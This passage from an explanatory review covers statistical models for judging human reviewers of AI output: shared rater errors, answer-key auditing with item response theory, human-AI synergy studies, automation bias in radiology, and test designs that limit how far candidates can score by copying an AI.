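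*Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) combined the two approaches. It compared 18 models, with and without item difficulty and with and without separate rates for the two kinds of mistake. In one data set, five dentists looked for early tooth decay in roughly 4,000 X-rays. In the other, nearly 200 online workers judged whether one sentence implied another. Han and colleagues simulated new ratings from each fitted model and checked whether they resembled the real ones.

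On the dental data, three models passed the test by the researchers' count, all with item difficulty and separate rates for the two kinds of mistake. Dawid and Skene's model correctly reproduced how many X-rays each dentist flagged, but not how many dentists flagged each X-ray. The dentists agreed more than it predicted, as one would expect if some X-rays are easy for everyone. This shows that a model needs item difficulty to describe the votes. The test compared simulated votes with real votes, not with the true state of the teeth, so it doesn't show whether the better-fitting models identified decay more accurately.

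### When all the raters share a blind spot

All these models rely on agreement among raters, but raters can agree because they make the same mistake. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project in which annotators marked names in text and tended to miss the same hard-to-spot ones, which raised their agreement.

Return to U, V and W, and add 20 faulty summaries that each leave out an important fact. None of the three raters checks for omissions, so all of them pass all 20. Refitting Dawid and Skene's model to the 220 summaries gives this result:

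| | True value | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| U's catch rate | 75% | 84% |
| V's and W's catch rate | 58% | 69% |
| Share of faulty summaries among those that nobody flagged | 32% | 2.5% |

The model fits the new table perfectly, so no test of fit could reveal the problem. A model that included item difficulty would also wrongly count the 20 omissions among the easiest items in the set because everybody gave the same answer, even though they were the hardest items for these raters.

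Adding more raters with the same blind spot would make the problem worse. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER* that a method which assumes independent judgments can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label when a shared bias persists. A further inspection adds no information if it would give the same result whether the label is right or the bias produced it. They suggest switching to a different kind of check, such as having someone label the item from scratch instead of asking whether the existing label looks right.

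Diversity among reviewers helps less than one might expect if each of them makes many errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two reviewers both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates on false claims and r is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, they share errors on 0.5% of false claims if the errors are independent and on up to 5% if they overlap completely. The researchers tested language models, not people. In one comparison, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims, because the models' individual error rates mattered too.

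Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They give both reviewers a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A reviewer who accepts both has made a mistake, so the share of pairs on which both reviewers do this is a lower bound on how often they make the same error. The check misses reviewers who accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

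### Verifying some of the items

The more general remedy is to find out the truth about some items by other means. In the example with the omissions, an employer could take 20 of the 65 summaries that nobody flagged and have an expert compare them with the original articles. The model predicts that the expert will find at most about one faulty summary, but the average would be six. The sample has to include summaries on which all the raters agreed, because an expert who checks only the disputed ones will miss the mistakes that the raters share.

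Analysts can build verified items into the model. In GLAD, they do this by fixing those items' true labels, which also improves the estimates for everything else. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, simulated how much verification helps with five imperfect tests for a parasitic infection, which play the same role as five raters. The simulation assumed 250 people, 8% of them infected. When the tests shared errors and nobody's infection status had been verified, average errors in the estimated share of infections a test catches ranged from 40 percentage points too low to 20 too high. Verifying 20% of the people cut the largest of these errors to about 10 points. The simulation also compared three ways of modelling shared errors, or their absence. How well a model fit the data was a poor guide to whether it was right, but choosing the wrong model did much less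 harm than having no verified cases.

Even so, a model that wrongly assumes independent errors can be better than the usual alternative of treating one imperfect judge as the truth, as *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found in simulations of medical tests. The experts who verify AI outputs can also be imperfect judges. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) notes that "gold labels" are often expert annotations that researchers treat as ground truth, and experts may share the raters' blind spots.

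Verified items can also be used to estimate how often an annotator makes mistakes. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) had one annotator look for wrong labels in image benchmarks, and mixed in 30 images whose correct labels were known. The annotator never called a correct label wrong but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. If such an annotator reports that 20% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, the corrected figure is 0.20 / (1 − 0.29), or 28%. A few dozen verified items can reveal a serious problem but are too few to measure it precisely. Here the 29% comes from only 14 wrong labels, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 58%, which would put the corrected figure between 22% and 48%.

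### Finding mistakes in an answer key

Answer keys contain errors too, and a reviewer who is right where the key is wrong loses marks for it. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for such errors in seven benchmarks for language models, using the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions. They used a four-parameter model, which adds a ceiling d to the three-parameter one:

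P = g + (d − g)F

The ceiling is the chance that even an extremely able respondent matches the key. On a hard question with a correct key, weak models fail and strong ones succeed. If the key is wrong, stronger models are often less likely to match it than weaker ones. Land and Bikel fitted each question with the ceiling at 1 and again with it at 0, and flagged the questions that fit better with it at 0.

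Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong keys, compared with 81.5% when the researchers ranked questions with GLAD. An AI model decided which keys were wrong by weighing the judgments of several strong models, so the evaluation isn't independent of the opinions those models share. As described above, the method also can't distinguish a faulty key from a question on which weak models guess and strong models all choose the same tempting wrong answer. Land and Bikel therefore treat the flagged questions as a list for people to review, not as corrections. When the best human reviewers keep "failing" an item, it would likewise be wise to check the key before lowering their scores.

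### Equal accuracy, unequal ability

A common objection to IRT is that its ability estimates depend on the analyst's choice of model. Two reviewers who catch the same number of errors can receive different scores. Suppose a test has four planted errors of equal difficulty. Two of them distinguish sharply between strong and weak reviewers (a = 2 in the two-parameter model), and the other two distinguish only weakly (a = 0.5). One reviewer catches only the first two errors, and another catches only the last two. Both catch 50% of the errors, so the Rasch model gives each an ability of 0. The two-parameter model gives the first reviewer about 0.86 and the second about −0.86.

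Jo and Wilson (*Position*, 2026) argue that this is a reason to state the theory behind a score, not to avoid theories. Even a plain percentage depends on a theory, since it counts every item as equally informative. When they tested seven language models, accuracy and IRT ability generally ranked the models alike, but one model with the same accuracy on two tasks had a lower estimated ability on the easier task. They recommend repeating an analysis under other plausible statistical models and explaining any differences.

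The definition of an error can matter as much as the formula. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analysed the same human labels under two definitions. Ambiguous items had more errors when the shared consensus label counted as the truth, but fewer when the standard was each annotator's own self-evaluation.

For the two reviewers with equal catch rates, the extra weight on the first two errors is justified only if the a values are reliable, and estimating them reliably takes many reviewers. The weighting may also be irrelevant to the employer's decision. If the last two errors are omissions that could harm a patient, the second reviewer may be the better hire, whatever their estimated ability. A predicted catch rate for the kinds of error that occur in the job is more useful than a single ability score to the employer, who can test the prediction on verified items that were not used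 to fit the model.

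## Separating ability alone from ability with an AI

The rating models in the last section describe how well people judge finished work. When people work with an AI, their results also depend on how well they get useful answers out of it. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) used IRT to estimate this ability separately from the ability to solve problems alone. A revision with the same title (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalyses the same 667 people and adds a second data set, in which people see an AI's answer and decide whether to accept it.

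### Three quantities and the data behind them

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) collected the original answers for *ChatBench*, a data set built on 396 multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. For each of the nine questions, about half of the participants had to give their own answer before they could use the chatbot.

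For people working alone, Riedl and Weidmann use the basic Rasch model, with θ as the person's ability when working alone and b as the question's difficulty. For people working with a chatbot, the model becomes:

P(correct with the AI) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(κ − b − γ)))

Here κ (kappa) is the person's ability with the AI, and γ (gamma) is the change in the question's difficulty when people have the AI. Ability with the AI includes skills such as writing a clear prompt and deciding whether to believe the reply.

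About 20 people answered each question, roughly 5 alone and 15 with a chatbot. Their answers show how hard the question is alone and with a chatbot, which makes it possible to tell whether each person did better or worse than expected. Each person answered a random selection of the questions alone, so those questions were no harder on average than the others.

As in any Rasch model, the zero point is a convention, so we cannot tell from the data whether the AI makes people more able or the questions easier. Setting the average of γ to zero treats the whole average gain as an increase in people's ability.

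The questions also came in 33 batches of twelve, with no question in more than one batch, and each person got only one batch. The batches can be compared only because people were assigned to them at random.

Three solo answers are too few to measure one person's ability precisely. The typical uncertainty in the estimate of an individual's solo ability (0.91) was larger than the estimated spread of ability among people (0.85). Riedl and Weidmann therefore draw conclusions about the whole group rather than individuals.

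### How much the chatbots helped

In the first version of their study, Riedl and Weidmann reported average gains over working alone of 29 percentage points with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. In the revision, the gains are 24 and 16 points, and their margins of error overlap, so it is unclear which chatbot helped more.

Whether people also beat the AI depends on how the AI is tested. Riedl and Weidmann give the chatbots' own accuracy as 71% and 39%. These figures match a test in which the chatbot had to reply with a single letter. Both did much better when they could write out their reasoning, as they do in a conversation. Averaging ChatBench's results over all 396 questions gives:

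| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 58% | 61% |
| AI alone, one-letter answers | 71% | 39% |
| AI alone, free-text answers | 87% | 64% |
| People with the AI | 78% | 71% |

By the free-text standard, people with GPT-4o did 9 points worse than GPT-4o alone, while people with Llama did 7 points better than Llama alone.

The choice of test also affects the claim that people gained even on questions the AI could not solve. Riedl and Weidmann counted a question as unsolvable if the AI got it right in at most half of its one-letter attempts. But on elementary mathematics Llama scored 43% with one-letter answers and 88% in free text, so it could probably solve many of these "unsolvable" questions in conversation.

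A later analysis in the revised paper uses the free-text scores and is more convincing. On questions that the person and the AI would each probably get wrong alone, the pairs scored 4.6 points higher (95% interval 0.9 to 8.1) than they would have by always taking the answer of whichever partner was more likely to be right.

### Evidence for a second ability

Riedl and Weidmann found a correlation of only 0.34 between people's ability alone and their ability with an AI, whereas a single ability would put the same people at the top in both settings. The model with two abilities also predicted held-out answers clearly better than a model with one.

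The correlation was higher, at 0.64 (0.48 to 0.79), among people who had answered six questions alone, whose solo ability is easier to estimate. Estimates of solo ability from two separate rounds of questions correlated with each other at only 0.82 (0.61 to 0.98). The fairest comparison is probably between 0.64 and 0.82, and their ranges overlap. The two abilities seem to differ, but perhaps by much less than 0.34 suggests.

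Solo ability also mattered less once people had an AI. An advantage of one unit of log odds when working alone corresponded to an advantage of about 0.46 with a chatbot. Weaker participants gained the most, partly because the strongest had little room to improve.

Riedl and Weidmann link ability with an AI to perspective-taking, or working out what the AI knows and what it needs to be told. They had GPT-4.1 rate each person's messages for signs of it, such as supplying missing context or questioning a doubtful reply. People with higher ratings did better with the chatbot, but they did not clearly do better when working alone. When someone's messages showed more perspective-taking than usual, the chatbot's replies also tended to be better.

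The link is weak. The ratings correlated at 0.22 with the part of ability with an AI that is unrelated to solo ability, accounting for about 5% of its variation. The evidence that perspective-taking matters more with an AI than without one also disappears under some reasonable alternative assumptions. Since the ratings come from the prompts, they may partly measure how well people write prompts. Riedl and Weidmann adjusted for length, spelling and readability, but they do not claim to have shown that perspective-taking causes better results.

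### Solving problems is not the same as catching errors

A person can have high ability with an AI without catching any of its errors. Someone who submits every answer a strong AI gives will score as well as the AI does. People can also raise their scores by using their own knowledge where they have it and trusting the AI elsewhere, as in the sandwiching experiments.

How well people do with an AI depends a lot on what they ask it. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which a person ended up with the wrong answer, even though GPT-4o had answered the same question correctly 50 times out of 50 when given the full text. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the others its answer was wrong or unclear, often because the person had left out information or asked a slightly different question. Better prompts might have prevented many of these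 failures, but a reviewer who receives a finished answer can't improve the prompt.

Riedl and Weidmann also found that people's ability with an AI, separate from their solo ability, made more difference on questions the AI tended to get right. If this ability consisted mainly of correcting the AI's mistakes, it should have made more difference on questions the AI tended to get wrong.

People showed some judgment about whom to believe. In 1,395 cases, either the person's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both. In these cases, the share of their own right answers that people kept and the share of the AI's right answers that they adopted added up to 147%. The total would have been 100% if people had had no sense of which answer was right. However, the AI was scored on the one-letter test, so in some cases where it was counted as wrong, it may have confirmed the person's correct answer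 during the conversation.

### When the AI is right and when it is wrong

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment that is closer to oversight. Participants judged whether each of 50 book reviews or 50 beer reviews was positive or negative, or answered 20 logical-reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Some worked alone. Others saw an AI's answer and its confidence, usually with an explanation, but could not talk to it. On all three tasks, people with the AI were more accurate on average than people alone or the AI alone.

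Riedl and Weidmann split these results by whether the AI was right. The accuracies below follow from the averages they report, and the changes are in percentage points:

| Task | Accuracy where the AI was right, alone → with AI | Accuracy where the AI was wrong, alone → with AI | Overall change | Overall change if half of the AI's answers were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 89% → 95% | 81% → 70% | +3.5 | −2.3 |
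| Beer reviews | 81% → 92% | 86% → 73% | +7.4 | −1.0 |
| LSAT | 58% → 83% | 59% → 44% | +11.1 | +5.3 |

The AI got 23 questions wrong across the three tasks, and people who saw its answers did worse than people working alone on every one of them. The overall gains depended on the AI being right most of the time. For the reviews, Bansal and colleagues had arranged this by choosing examples on which the AI was 84% accurate, about as accurate as people. The last column assumes people would trust the AI just as much if it erred more often, but they would probably trust it less, because they learned the correct answer after each question.

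Mammography shows a similar pattern. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on a test of 60 cases in which an AI had produced 14 false negatives and 14 false positives. On the false negatives, radiologists without the AI had 32% higher sensitivity than those who used it. The AI was wrong in nearly half of the cases, so an overall score on this set would be a poor guide to performance in ordinary screening.

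Riedl and Weidmann see the losses on the 23 questions as evidence that conversation matters, since people talking to a chatbot had gained even where it seemed unable to help. But the two comparisons define failure differently. Bansal's participants saw a wrong answer, while the chatbots had only failed a one-letter test.

The losses need not mean that people became worse at judging the AI's answers. Each review has only two possible verdicts, so overruling a wrong AI answer is a catch and overruling a right one is a false alarm. For people working alone, a catch means that their verdict differed from an AI answer they had not seen. A rough calculation from the averages in the table gives:

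| | d' alone | d' with AI | c alone | c with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Beer reviews | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

Seeing the AI's answer made people more reluctant to disagree with it but hardly changed how well they could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. With only 16% of the answers wrong and both kinds of mistake equally bad, the best threshold is about 0.8 by the formula in the first section. People's thresholds moved towards that value, which is why their accuracy rose while their catch rate fell.

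### Judgment and deference

Riedl and Weidmann also estimated how much individuals differ. Their model gives each person a judgment score and a deference score, after allowing for the difficulty of each question:

log odds of a right answer = question effect + judgment + deference, if the AI is right

log odds of a right answer = question effect + judgment − deference, if the AI is wrong

The formulas leave out terms that are the same for everyone who saw the same kind of explanation. Judgment corresponds to d'/2 in the signal detection formula, and deference to the threshold c. Judgment and deference can be separated because every participant in a task judged the same questions, some with a right answer from the AI and some with a wrong one. People varied almost as much in deference as in judgment on the beer reviews and the LSAT, and about half as much in deference as in judgment on the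 book reviews.

Reviewers with equal judgment can look better or worse than each other depending on how much they defer to the AI and whether it is right. Suppose two reviewers both have a judgment of 1.5 units of log odds and answer questions of average difficulty, but one has a deference of 1.5 and the other has a deference of 0. The deferential reviewer is right 95% of the time when the AI is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. The independent reviewer is right 82% of the time in both cases.

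| Share of the AI's answers that are right | Deferential reviewer's accuracy | Independent reviewer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 82% |
| 70% | 82% | 82% |
| 50% | 73% | 82% |

A manager who tested two reviewers with a reliable AI would prefer the one who defers more to the AI, and might regret that choice after moving the reviewer to a less reliable one. Reporting each reviewer's accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong avoids this problem, provided the test contains enough of each.

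### Treating the questions as a sample

The AI got only seven LSAT questions wrong. If its mistakes on most of those seven were easy to spot, the people who saw its answers would do better than they would on another set of LSAT questions. As with the mammography test sets, recruiting more participants would not remove this problem. Bansal and colleagues' comparison accounted for chance in who took part but treated the questions as fixed, so its result strictly applies only to those questions.

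Riedl and Weidmann repeated the analysis with the questions as a random sample from a larger pool, much as multi-reader multi-case analysis does with patients. They estimated how hard each question was and then repeatedly gave the questions new random weights, to imitate drawing other sets. The table shows how far people with the AI outperformed the better of people alone and the AI alone, in percentage points:

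| Task | Estimated advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 3.6 | 1.0 to 6.6 |
| Beer reviews | 4.8 | 1.0 to 7.2 |
| LSAT | 4.2 | −2.1 to 9.9 |

The advantage held up on both sets of reviews but not on the LSAT. The LSAT estimate is no smaller than the others, but twenty questions are too few to tell whether the advantage exists there.

Even these intervals may be too narrow for the LSAT. The reweighting kept the AI's accuracy fixed at 65%, but that figure comes from only 20 questions and has a standard error of about 11 points. On another 20 questions, the AI might score much higher or lower, which would change the value of deferring to it.

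### Radiologists who receive an AI's predictions

In Bansal's experiment, different people worked with and without the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, also had some radiologists read the same X-rays with and without the AI, so comparing the two readings cancels out both the reader's skill and the difficulty of the case. The 227 radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities in chest X-rays of past patients. They saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's predicted probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both.

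The researchers used three designs because each has a weakness:

| Radiologists | Procedure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 159 | Read 60 patients once each, 15 under each condition | No reader sees the same case with and without the AI |
| 33 | Read 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of a case | Readers might remember a case or its AI prediction |
| 35 | Read 50 patients without the AI, then again with it | A second look might help even without the AI |

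The results were similar in all three. The ground truth was the average judgment of five chest specialists, so accuracy here means agreement with that average.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, the average gap between their probability estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The predictions improved their accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

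To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how the radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own opinion:

log odds with the AI = 0.26 × evidence from the AI + 0.88 × own log odds

An ideal reader would give a weight of 1 to both their own assessment and the AI's prediction, after discounting any evidence that both had taken from the X-ray. The radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. A prediction that should have multiplied the odds of an abnormality by 10 multiplied them by only about 1.8.

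Giving the AI too little weight wastes some of its help but does not by itself make decisions worse than they would be without the AI. The harm came from a second error, which was that the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence although it came from the same image they had read. Suppose 15% of patients have an abnormality, a radiologist puts the chance for one patient at 20%, and the AI says 40%. Because 40% is well above the usual rate, the radiologist takes it as new evidence, and the model predicts a revised estimate of 29%. But the AI may have reacted to the same faint shadow the radiologist had already considered, in which case the radiologist counts the shadow twice. When the AI's predictions were between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, although the best use of the two opinions would have lowered them.

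The estimated weights depend on the assumption that the radiologists' stated probabilities capture everything they and the AI had both seen. The finding that the AI did not help on average does not require this assumption. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. The AI they tested dates from 2019, and a more accurate one would change how many cases should go to each.

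About 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI. Neither their experience nor their accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit, but those with a more realistic view of their own accuracy tended to gain more.

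## Tests in which the reviewer may use an AI

A reviewer who has an AI checker could score well on a test without any skill by submitting the AI's verdict without checking anything. The AI fact-checker that Jain and colleagues built judged 87.7% of sentences correctly by itself. Human raters without it averaged 75.1% at first and 82.7% after more practice, so a typical rater would have scored higher by copying the AI.

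Forbidding AI doesn't reliably stop reviewers from using it. ICML, a machine-learning conference, assigned some of its 2026 reviewers to a policy banning language models, which they had agreed to follow. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that 506 of them broke the ban, in 795 reviews. The real number is probably higher, because the check mainly caught people who copied the AI's output directly.

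Peh and colleagues let candidates use an AI, and they try to measure what the person adds. They present the theory behind the SIAA Standard, a test they are developing as a commercial product at the Straits Institute for Applied AI. Candidates do realistic tasks from many professions with a live AI assistant. Only some of the tasks involve checking an AI's draft, but the theory applies to any test item that an AI can attempt.

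### The AI floor

Peh and colleagues define a cheap strategy as one that takes almost no effort and none of the skill the item is supposed to test. The simplest is to paste in the task and submit the AI's reply unchanged. A candidate could also paste the task in pieces, pass each new message on to the AI, or make mechanical edits to its reply. An item's AI floor is the highest success rate that any cheap strategy achieves. If pasting the whole task passes 20% of the time and pasting it in pieces passes 45% of the time, the floor is 0.45.

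The model assumes that a person who can do the human part of an item passes it, and that everyone else falls back on a cheap strategy. Let F be the chance that the person can do the human part, which rises with ability as in the two-parameter model, and let c be the floor (the first section called it g, and used c for the threshold). Then

P = F + (1 − F)c = c + (1 − c)F

This is the three-parameter model, with the AI's success rate as the floor instead of the chance of a lucky guess. On a multiple-choice question, the number of options limits that chance, but the AI's success rate can be anywhere from 0 to 1. If it is 1, everyone passes, and the item provides no information about the reviewer's skill.

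The fact-checker described above is wrong on about 12 of every 100 sentences. If it gives the same verdict every time someone asks, the floor is 0 on those 12 sentences and 1 on the other 88. Under the model's assumption, a test of 100 sentences would then distinguish between reviewers only on those 12.

### Whether people behave as the model assumes

Experiments by Shaw and Nave at the University of Pennsylvania allow a direct test of the assumption. In one, 359 people tried to solve seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some worked alone, and others could ask a chat assistant, which randomly gave the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others. Asking the assistant takes little effort, so the floor was 1 when it was right and 0 when it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, which gives an estimate of F.

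| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate the model predicts | 100% | 45.8% |
| Actual success rate | 71.0% | 31.5% |

Both predictions failed. When the assistant was wrong, it misled roughly 31% of the people who could have solved the puzzle alone (1 − 31.5/45.8). When it was right, only about 46% of those who could not have solved it alone benefited. Participants opened the chat on only about half of the puzzles, but when they did, they followed wrong answers 80% of the time.

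Low stakes may explain some of this. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. These participants overruled the assistant's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for a control group. Job candidates might be more careful too, though they would not normally get feedback after every answer.

Reviewers also depart from the model. Jain and colleagues tested raters on the sentences the fact-checker was least confident about. When its verdict was right, raters who saw the verdict and its reasoning were correct 84% to 86% of the time, although copying the verdict would have made them correct every time. When the verdict was wrong, raters who saw it did worse than those who didn't.

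People can also score far below the floor. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave people descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name possible causes. Three language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of the conversations, often because users had left out symptoms. When a model did mention one, users frequently failed to include it in their final answer.

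The floor is still useful to a test designer, because it measures how well a candidate could do by copying the AI competently. But treating it as the success rate of real people who lack the skill would be risky, because some of them will score below it, which the model doesn't allow. Some capable people will also follow the AI into errors they would have avoided alone, as one would expect if ability with an AI is partly a separate trait.

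### What the floor costs

Statisticians describe how much an item reveals about a person's ability as its information. The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the items' total information. Without a floor, an item in the two-parameter model has information a²F(1 − F). Peh and colleagues show that a floor multiplies this by

1 − c/P = (1 − c) × F/P

F/P is the share of passes that come from the reviewer's skill rather than from the AI. When the reviewer's ability equals the item's difficulty, F is 1/2 and P is (1 + c)/2, so the item keeps (1 − c)/(1 + c) of the information it would give with no floor. With a floor of c = 0.5, the item keeps a third of its information, so a test needs three such items to replace one with no floor. With a floor of 0.1, it keeps 82%.

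The loss also depends on the reviewer. With a floor of 0.5 and a = 1, the formula gives:

| Reviewer's ability | Can do the human part (F) | Passes (P) | Information kept | Items needed in place of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units below the difficulty | 12% | 56% | 11% | 9.4 |
| Equal to the difficulty | 50% | 75% | 33% | 3 |
| 2 units above the difficulty | 88% | 94% | 47% | 2.1 |

Weaker reviewers pass mostly because of the AI, so a pass is weak evidence of their own skill. A reviewer with no skill would pass 50% of the time, hardly less often than the reviewer in the first row. A high floor is therefore a particular problem for an employer who mainly wants to identify unreliable reviewers.

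### Estimating the floor before the test

Test designers usually estimate the guessing rate from candidates' answers. They can estimate an AI floor before any candidate sees the item, by trying the cheap strategies themselves with the AI model that candidates will use. If none of n runs passes, the upper limit on that strategy's success rate, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Five runs without a pass show only that the pass rate is below 0.45, because a strategy that passes 45% of the time would still fail five times in a row about 5% of the time. Ten runs without a pass show that the rate is below 0.26, and it takes 29 to show that it is below 0.10.

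Testing several strategies requires more runs, since each strategy adds another chance of a misleadingly clean result. Peh and colleagues' proposed admission rule accounts for this by dividing the allowed 5% chance of error by the number of strategies. With three strategies, showing that none succeeds more than 10% of the time takes 39 clean runs of each, or 117 in all. The rule also requires that a careful user can get full marks, because these strategies would also score low on an impossible item.

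The SIAA Standard screens new items with five runs of plain copying. An item could have no passes in those runs and still have a floor just under 0.45, in which case it would keep about 38% of its information. Whether an item holds up also depends on the strategy used. Ten of the first 16 items withstood plain copying without help from follow-up questions, but only three of those ten withstood the strongest low-effort strategies in every condition.

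### New models and new wording

Each floor is specific to an item and an AI model, so a new model can make an old item useless. Hume, in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, describes how this happened to a test that Anthropic uses to hire engineers. Candidates had four hours to make a program run faster, and could use AI. By May 2025, more than half of them would have done better by handing the whole task to Anthropic's coding tool. The next model, Claude Opus 4, outscored almost all candidates. Hume made the task harder and cut the time to two hours, but Claude Opus 4.5 later matched the best human score within that limit.

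The third version uses puzzles with a tiny, unusual set of programming instructions. Early scores fit well with the quality of candidates' past work, but Hume regrets that the puzzles are less like the job. Designers of a test for reviewers could face the same choice, because the errors an AI misses may not be the ones that matter most at work.

Peh and colleagues treat a change of model as a change of test. Designers must estimate every floor again, drop items whose floors have risen too far, and use anchor items to link the new scores to the old ones. They must also check the anchors, because if the new model raises an anchor's floor, later candidates will pass it more often and seem more able than earlier ones.

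Small changes in wording can have the same effect. In one item, the designers added six facts that filled gaps in the background material but didn't change what a person had to do. An AI given the whole task made a telltale mistake 9 times out of 10 before the change and 4 times out of 10 after it. That would raise the success rate of copying from about 0.1 to 0.6, and cut the information kept at the item's difficulty from 82% to 25%. Most conditions had only five or ten runs, so luck may explain part of the change. Still, designers who produce many versions of an item by changing its details can't assume that they all have the same floor.

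### Scoring people who check an AI's draft

An obvious way to test reviewers is to give them a draft with planted errors and the source document, but a candidate could get a perfect catch rate by pasting both into the AI. When Peh and colleagues gave the AI both documents, it corrected every error in all 15 runs.

The test scores false alarms as well as hits, so checking items mix unsupported statements with true ones, some of them surprising. To pass, a candidate must correct the errors and leave the true statements alone. Peh and colleagues recommend estimating d' from several items together, since each item contains only a few errors. But d' doesn't separate the person's skill from the AI's, because anyone who forwards the AI's corrections gets the AI's score.

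The designers wanted the AI to plant the errors, but it refused all five times they told it to state a falsehood about the candidate's materials. It sometimes explained why, which would have revealed the plan. Software therefore inserts the errors after the AI writes its draft.

Some other items withhold important information until the candidate has started working. An AI reply written before the information arrives can't take it into account, however capable the model is. But candidates can pass each new message to the AI, so the designers have to test that strategy too.

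### Questions with the AI switched off

After a candidate submits work, the software locks it and switches off the AI. The candidate then answers short questions about the work. Peh and colleagues argue that people who can't explain their work can't correct or defend it. An answer is right if it accurately describes the work, even if the work is wrong. The questions therefore distinguish candidates who submitted faulty work from those who didn't know what they had submitted. As a precedent, the paper cites research in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code had passed every test.

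Asking a reviewer such questions would show whether they understood the verdict they forwarded. The answers would be weaker evidence that the reviewer could have reached the verdict alone, since someone who reads the AI's explanation before submitting may be able to repeat it. The questions may also favour fluent readers and writers, as Peh and colleagues acknowledge.

### Evidence from simulated candidates

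The evidence for the SIAA Standard comes from simulations. Peh and colleagues saved about 700 runs of low-effort strategies, all with one language model. They also graded 155 runs of plain copying on 12 items. One run reached the passing standard, 85 reached only the basic level below it, and 69 fell short of that. Copying therefore succeeded in 0.6% of runs, but it would have succeeded in 55% if the basic level had been enough to pass.

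The risk is probably higher than the observed rate of one pass in 155 runs, because the designers had revised items against the same model until copying failed, and the runs did not include the stronger strategies that defeated several items.

Simulated candidates may also be poor substitutes for people. When the designers told an AI to play candidates who shared too much data or checked too much, it mostly acted carefully anyway. In a study by Bean and colleagues, simulated users scored better than the human participants and predicted their performance poorly.

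Peh and colleagues have not yet validated the test with human candidates. They propose a study of people told to copy, people told to make light edits, and careful users, to show whether the simulated floors predict real ones. They also need to compare the automated marker with trained human markers, compare test results with supervisors' judgments of real work, and check that the items are fair to different groups.

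An AI assistant helped design and run the simulations, marked the runs and drafted the paper. Peh and colleagues have not released the transcripts, because they contain live test questions. Outsiders can therefore check the mathematics but not the marking.
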